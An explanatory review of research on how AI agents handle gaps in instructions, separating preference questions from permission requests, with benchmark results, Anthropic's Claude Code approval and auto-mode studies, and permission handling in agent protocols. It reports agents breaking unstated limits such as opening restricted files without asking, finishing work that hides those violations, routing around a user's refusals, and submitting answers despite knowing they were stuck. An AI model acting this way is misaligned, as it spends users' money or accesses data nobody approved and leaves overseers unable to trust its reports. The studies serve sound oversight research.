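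Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL instructions and the question tool but no access to the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it had access. An agent that reads "quick pit stops" may expect the database to define the term, and has to look there to find out that it doesn't.

The GPT results seem at odds with those of Pu and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model. Training may have changed the behaviour between versions, but the tests also differ. A model might question an instruction that lacks a file name, yet carry on when, an hour into the work, it finds seven similar columns in a database. A model's asking rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

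### Missing goals and missing limits

*AM-Bench* comes closest to testing preferences, facts and authorization separately. Its 48 tasks have versions with an ambiguous or missing goal (what the user wants), context (mostly facts such as which source to use) or constraint (what the agent may do or open). The researchers tested five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, GLM-5.3, and two versions of DeepSeek-V4) in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total. Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered, so a run that ended with a sensible question usually counted as incomplete.

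| What the instructions left unclear | Completed the task | Kept to the limits | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | Not reported |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

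When the instructions left out the goal, agents mostly failed to finish. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as with complete instructions, but broke the unstated limits almost every time and seldom asked about them. A user who looked only at the finished work would see nothing wrong. In one task, writing a report from access logs, the same agent produced identical reports whether or not it had opened restricted files.

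The researchers estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped by replacing the result of every run that included a question with the same agent's average under complete instructions. On this estimate, clarifying goals would have raised completion by 15.4 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Clarifying constraints would have raised compliance by only 4.5 points.

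The gain is small because agents asked in only about one in twenty of those runs, and the estimate leaves the rest unchanged. An answer about limits may still be useful, since the same agents kept to the limits 98.7% of the time when their instructions were complete. The estimate can also overstate the gain, because it ignores any violation that came before the question. An agent that opened a restricted file and then asked whether it was allowed to would count as if it had never opened it.

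A stronger objection to the 4.7% figure is that, in a scheduling task, an agent that opened the protected files was arguably following instructions. The complete instructions forbid the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The incomplete version omits that rule and the warnings in the tool descriptions, and it tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". Yang and colleagues' test of permission checkers had a similar flaw, because most of the limits appeared only in the answer key.

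The ambiguous version is a better test of how agents treat permission. It still forbids the agent from retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the restricted files as part of the final submission. A careful employee might well ask whether the rule covered those files. Across tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in 5.8% of runs and broke the constraints in more than half.

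The models in *AM-Bench* are the newest in any of these studies, so guessing is not limited to older models. None of the studies tests OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may behave differently.

### Answering a broader question

When instructions leave something out, a research agent can answer a different question from the one the user had in mind, even if it takes no risky action. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, using agents that search the web and write long reports. They first examined the logs of three junior researchers who had rewritten their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. The original questions often lacked limits on the topic, precise terms, or preferences about the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks.

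Researchers tested GPT-5.4 with search tools, along with two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. The agents had no tool for asking questions, though they could reply with a question instead of a report. A language model classified each response by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no awareness that anything was missing.

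Between 47% and 97% of responses were unaware, depending on the agent, the benchmark and the missing details. Agents asked in 0% to 18% of cases and stated an assumption in 3% to 53%. When the researchers removed all three kinds of detail, the reports' scores against the original question fell by 26% to 65%. The citations stayed about as accurate, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Removing only the preferences usually did the least harm, which suggests that many preferences about a report are not worth asking about before the research starts.

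One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But the shorter question, about using the drug for bleeding in general, is reasonable, and nothing in it shows that the user cares only about tonsils. Some of the "unaware" responses were therefore sensible answers to the question as written. A good human researcher might also have missed the gap.

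In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that did not notice the gap in the instructions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed mainly the more serious gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. The scores also do not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can quickly correct it.

### What Claude Code stops for

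In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy with real users, when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. The first two are mostly preference questions, and together they were more than four times as common as permission requests.

That ratio doesn't show that missing preferences are four times as common as missing permissions, because the 11% figure may be low for two other reasons. The software around Claude Code can ask the user for approval itself, so the model may have less need to, which shouldn't worry a designer. The worrying possibility is that the agent fails to notice when it lacks permission, as the agents in *AM-Bench* seemed to.

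Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A sensible agent would do this because complex tasks leave more unspecified, and it fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped its less useful questions first. But the simplest tasks may also take fewer steps and give the agent fewer chances to ask, so the higher rate could reflect longer tasks as well as better judgment.

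The benchmarks and the deployment study measure different things. A benchmark has an answer key, so researchers can count the guesses. In ordinary use, they have a record of the model's questions but usually not of its silent guesses, unless the user spots a mistake. Anthropic's percentages cover the times Claude Code stopped, so they can't show how often it should have stopped and didn't. The benchmarks also contain far more gaps than ordinary requests do, and often provide no one who can answer a question.

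### Why agents guess

One common explanation is that developers train models to finish tasks. Elfeki and colleagues argue that neither rewards for passing tests nor rewards based on human ratings penalise a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. *AssistanceZero* makes a similar argument about ratings of single replies. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Qwen 3 Coder could ask useful questions but never did so voluntarily in the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. When the instructions made questions compulsory, it asked about six per issue and solved roughly as many issues as Claude Sonnet 4.

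Training can also change how inclined a model is to ask. After Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, even in the domain it had not trained on. This shows that the right rewards can reduce guessing, but it doesn't prove that rewards for completion caused the guessing, because none of these studies had access to the training of the commercial models. A model can also be good at finishing tasks and still ask many questions, as GPT-5.2 does.

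Scoring may also encourage guessing. Many benchmarks supply complete instructions and check only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that asks. If nobody can answer, asking is worse than guessing. Suppose an agent has a 0.3 probability of guessing correctly, a correct result scores 1, and both a wrong result and an unanswered question score 0. Guessing then scores 0.3 on average. Asking would be the better choice only if the benchmark subtracted more than about 0.43 points for a wrong result, since 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.3.

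The arithmetic is sound, but such scores affect an agent's behaviour only if developers train on them or use them to choose between versions of a model. Developers plausibly do, since companies compete on benchmark results. None of these studies compared models that differed only in how their developers scored wrong guesses, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A third possibility is that agents don't notice the gap. Hosseini and colleagues found this when preference lists didn't settle a choice, and it fits the many unaware responses from research agents. It also fits the tests by Elfeki and colleagues, in which the GPT models failed mostly because they acted on wrong beliefs, and their failures changed little when they could ask for help.

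The wording of an instruction seems to affect whether an agent notices that information is missing. Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to see. In *AM-Bench*, agents likewise asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. A user who writes "the usual flight" may therefore get fewer questions than one who doesn't mention a flight at all.

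Models can notice that information is missing and still proceed without it. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A reminder to look for gaps would do little in such cases, because the agent has already found one.

The harness also accounts for some of the guessing. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its own company's harness, Codex, and in 10.5% in another, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, though they didn't test this. In *AM-Bench*, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. That gap was larger than the typical gap between models. A company may be able to get more questions from the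 same model by changing the software around it.

These explanations apply better to preferences than to permission. An agent that sees one flight in the morning and one in the evening has evidence that it doesn't know which the user prefers. Nothing on the airline's website shows that the user hasn't approved the $60 charge, or that an employer forbids paid changes. Training an agent to notice gaps will help least when the missing detail is a limit that nobody mentioned. To catch those cases, the agent or its software has to treat a charge as unauthorized by default, as Claude Code's classifier is meant to do.

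## How software separates the two requests and how people answer them

When an agent notices that it lacks a preference or a permission, software has to carry the request to the user and return the answer. A click on "OK" can mean "I like that one" or "go ahead and pay". If the software records both the same way, the agent may treat a preference as permission to act.

### One callback, two kinds of answer

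The Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents on Claude, sends both kinds of request through one callback, according to Anthropic's documentation. The developer writes this function, and the kit runs it whenever Claude needs the user's input. Claude pauses until the function returns an answer, however long that takes.

The function receives the name of the tool Claude wants to use. If the tool is "AskUserQuestion", Claude is asking for a preference. Each call can contain one to four questions with two to four options each, and developers can add a box for typed answers. The function returns the label of the chosen option or the user's own words.

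If Claude requests any other tool, the function returns "allow" or "deny". The user can also allow the action with changes, or allow it and save a rule so that later matching calls skip the prompt. A denial includes a message for Claude, such as "too expensive, leave it on Friday".

Choosing "Evening" in answer to a question therefore doesn't give Claude permission to book. When Claude calls the booking tool, the kit first checks the saved rules and the permission mode, and runs the callback only if they neither allow nor deny the call. If no rule covers bookings, the user gets a second prompt. But if the user has saved a rule that allows the booking tool, no prompt appears, and Claude can spend the $60 as soon as the user chooses "Evening".

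Even the second prompt may not show the charge. The callback receives the tool's inputs, which for a booking might be only a reference and a flight number. The developer would have to look up the charge and add it to the prompt.

### "Authorization required" in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents hand part of their work to other agents, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. It has two states for a task that is waiting for something. INPUT_REQUIRED means the agent needs more information from the user. The other is AUTH_REQUIRED, where "auth" could stand for authentication (proving who someone is) or authorization.

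The protocol's documentation describes this state inconsistently. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines it as "authentication is required". An A2A specification from May 2025 similarly used it for "secondary authentication", when an agent needed additional credentials. The current draft refers to an "authorization decision or credential", as quoted in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents. An agent can enter the state because it lacks a credential or because a destructive action needs a person's approval.

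A developer who reads "auth" only as authentication could mistake a login for permission. The Go library from A2A (2026) has one error for a request without valid credentials and another for a caller without permission.

Under the current draft, agents may not treat entering the state as authorization for anything. The draft does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Unless a developer or the credential's issuer has done so, an agent may not assume that a credential it received for one step covers later messages about the same task.

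If the agent that stops was working for a second agent, the second agent can pause its own task too, and so on until the request reaches a person. That person may be several agents away from the action. AGNTCY argues that the person needs to see both the goal they delegated and the specific action, because neither alone is enough to judge the request.

### When the user closes the window

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets a tool's server ask the user something in the middle of a task. For example, an airline's server could ask for a flight time. The protocol distinguishes three responses. "Accept" means the user submitted an answer, "decline" means they explicitly refused, and "cancel" means they dismissed the request without choosing. Pressing Escape counts as cancelling, as does a browser page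 that fails to load.

The same response has different consequences for a preference question and a permission request.

| Response | To "Morning or evening?" | To "May I spend $60 on the change?" |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The agent knows which flight the user chose | The agent may spend the $60 |
| Decline | The user may want neither flight, or may not want to choose | The agent may not spend the $60 |
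| Cancel | The agent still doesn't know, and can ask again or fall back on a guess | The agent still has no permission, and can ask again later |

Someone who closes a permission request during a phone call may not have read it. If the request was to buy a flight and the agent treats closing it as consent, the agent spends money nobody approved and records an approval that never happened. Software that predicts permission from past decisions could then learn from that false record. Treating the closed request as a refusal does less harm, but the agent may give up on a flight the user still wants.

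Agents can also misread a refusal. If a user declines to pay $60 for the evening flight, an agent that takes this as a dislike of evenings may book the morning flight, which carries the same charge. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. They couldn't tell whether the new route respected their refusals.

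When a user refuses an action, they often still want the agent to look for another way to do the task. An agent that may not read one file, for example, may be able to finish without it. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. In their example, a user could forbid an agent to read a password file, or forbid anything that requires the password. For the flight, the two refusals would be "not that one" and "don't spend money on this". A plain "no" could mean either, so the agent should ask which the user meant before trying another paid flight.

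An "accept" can be misleading too. Under MCP, apps that support default values should pre-fill forms with them, so a user may submit a choice they never looked at. For payments and passwords, the server must send the user to a web page instead of using a form in the app. Accepting then means only that the user agreed to open the page, and they may still leave without paying.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

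Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concludes that many users approve commands by reflex and examine plans more closely.

The two rates are weak evidence for that conclusion because most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If only one prompt in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who reads nothing approves 100%, so a 97% approval rate cannot show which of the two most users resemble.

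Plans are also rarer than commands and contain more for a user to object to. They mix preferences with permission, since the agent proposes both an approach and the actions needed to carry it out. A user who rejects a plan may only want a different database and have no objection to the agent's proposed actions. To find out whether people consider preferences more carefully than permissions, researchers would have to present the same decision in both forms.

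The 97% also leaves out actions that no longer produce a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they were nearly equivalent to approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

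### The study of 1,053 testers

A better test of attention is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

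Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model infers from the user's messages what the agent may do, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). These included 800 that the testers had approved, but it missed six that the testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

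The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. They may also have assumed the test environment was safe. Developers might look more carefully at a command that could destroy a month of their own work, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often they would catch such a command.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, the tendency to examine requests less carefully as they accumulate. But unless the vendor chose the timing at random, the late group may simply have contained more testers who were careless from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

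The 89% also covers only commands that were clearly dangerous from their text. Permission matters too for actions like a $60 charge, which is harmless in itself and wrong only if the user hasn't approved it. In Anthropic's earlier test on actions that went beyond what users had authorized, auto mode missed a larger share. Anthropic's comparison also doesn't include how many safe commands the testers and auto mode blocked, and a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

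Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a person who sees every command will stop the harmful ones.

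### Approval fatigue outside Anthropic

People who use coding agents report similar habits. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permission said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness may be more common than these figures suggest, since few people like to admit it. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, so their attention depended partly on the stakes.

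*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Reading such a prompt carefully would not have helped much, because a command like "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

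Users who turn on automatic approval may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved their attention from individual prompts to the work as a whole. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits they can undo, but an interruption comes too late for a nonrefundable payment.

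Users can also be active without judging what they see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defect when it made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and were highly confident in the work. The study concerned finished code rather than permission, but an undisclosed charge is similar because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

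Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the extra ones, but approval varied by action. Thirty let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it add $12 travel insurance, and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

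Yan is too strict in counting all of these approvals as failures to block overreach. The agent disclosed the lounge pass and its price, so anyone who then said yes authorized the purchase. They may simply have liked the idea, especially since the money was imaginary. The study does show that asking permission can persuade people to buy things. A third of the participants bought something they hadn't asked for because the agent proposed it.

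Another group of participants first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent later asked, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions, considerably more than the people who had set no rules. Yan cannot say why, partly because this group got requests only about actions they had marked "ask". But designers may be wrong to read "ask" as a sign of caution. These users had expressed a preference about how to decide, but postponed the decision. Yan calls this a "commitment-design problem", because a rule limits the agent only if the user decides something in advance.

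A history of approvals is also poor evidence of what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. A user who has approved ten $60 charges, for example, may have clicked quickly each time without considering whether they wanted the agent to pay.

### What a request should show

People refuse more harmful actions when the request gives them a reason to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In a typical harmful case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The study divided the volunteers into four groups that saw different amounts of information.

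| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

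Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, although stating the consequence also seemed to save time. Even the best version let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

The volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests even with the shortest prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, and people look harder for a problem if they expect to find one. An agent that asks for permission only when it needs it might get more careful answers for the same reason, and the user could more easily spend 33 seconds on each request.

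### Asking about the flight and the charge together

"Shall I book the evening flight?" combines a request for a preference with a request for permission, and it doesn't mention the $60. If the user says "yes", the agent knows which flight to book but not whether the user accepts the charge. A "no" is even less informative, because the user may want the morning flight or may have decided to stay with Friday.

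Asking "Which flight would you like?" avoids that problem but creates another. The user replies "the evening one", and the agent now has a recent message naming the flight it is about to book. An agent or a checking model could easily take this as approval of the booking and everything that comes with it, although the user might have kept the Friday flight if they had known about the $60.

An agent can also ask for permission without asking for a preference. In a study of agents that operate websites, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's Operator asked users to confirm sensitive steps such as placing an order. Participants were frustrated because Operator had already chosen among several valid options without consulting them. The paper adds that hidden terms are more likely to go unnoticed when an agent makes such choices alone. A user who sees only "Confirm order?" at the end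 can stop the purchase but has to interrupt the agent's work to get a different option.

One message can settle both matters if it discloses the charge and explains what each reply will do:

"You asked me to move your Friday flight to Saturday. There are seats at 9:00 and 18:00. Either change has a nonrefundable $60 fee. If you reply 'morning' or 'evening', I'll book that flight and charge the $60 to your saved card. If you reply 'neither', I'll keep your Friday flight."

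A user who replies "evening" here both states a preference and gives permission, because they know the agent will then pay the charge. The shorter "Morning or evening? Either costs $60" would probably work too, but some users would expect another chance to confirm before the agent paid. The option to reply "neither" matters because an agent that offers only a choice between two purchases is assuming that the user wants to buy something.

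The software then has to treat the reply as both a preference and a permission. In the Claude Agent SDK, the message could be a question with three options, but the answer would not by itself allow the booking, and the user might get a second prompt about the same $60. A developer could prevent this by recording the flight and the amount the user agreed to. If the booking matches both, the callback returns "allow" without asking again. If the airline now charges $75, the callback prompts the user again. This is looser than the Authorization Closure Graph, which accepts only the word "CONFIRM", but it saves the user a step and still ties the permission to a specific charge.

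### When to combine them

Combining the two requests works well when the same person can answer both, the options are few, and the agent needs both answers at about the same time. It also means fewer prompts, which may help people pay attention to the ones that remain.

Combining the two requests works badly if the person who chooses the flight isn't the person who pays for it. If an employer has to approve a $60 charge, the agent should ask the employee for a preference and then send the employer a separate permission request that names the chosen flight.

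When the options carry different charges, the agent should put the price next to each one, in the same form, because the way it presents the options can shape a preference the user is still forming. Suppose changing to the morning flight is free and changing to the evening flight costs $60. A message that says only "charges may apply" would leave out the fact most likely to affect the choice.

Plans are the hardest case because they can combine dozens of preferences and permissions in one approval. A user may approve a 12-step plan for reorganising a shared drive because they like the new folder structure, without noticing that step nine deletes the old folders. Asking about all 12 steps separately would bring back approval fatigue. The agent could instead list the deletion and any other irreversible steps above the plan and ask the user to approve those separately. The user could then accept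 the new structure but refuse the deletion.
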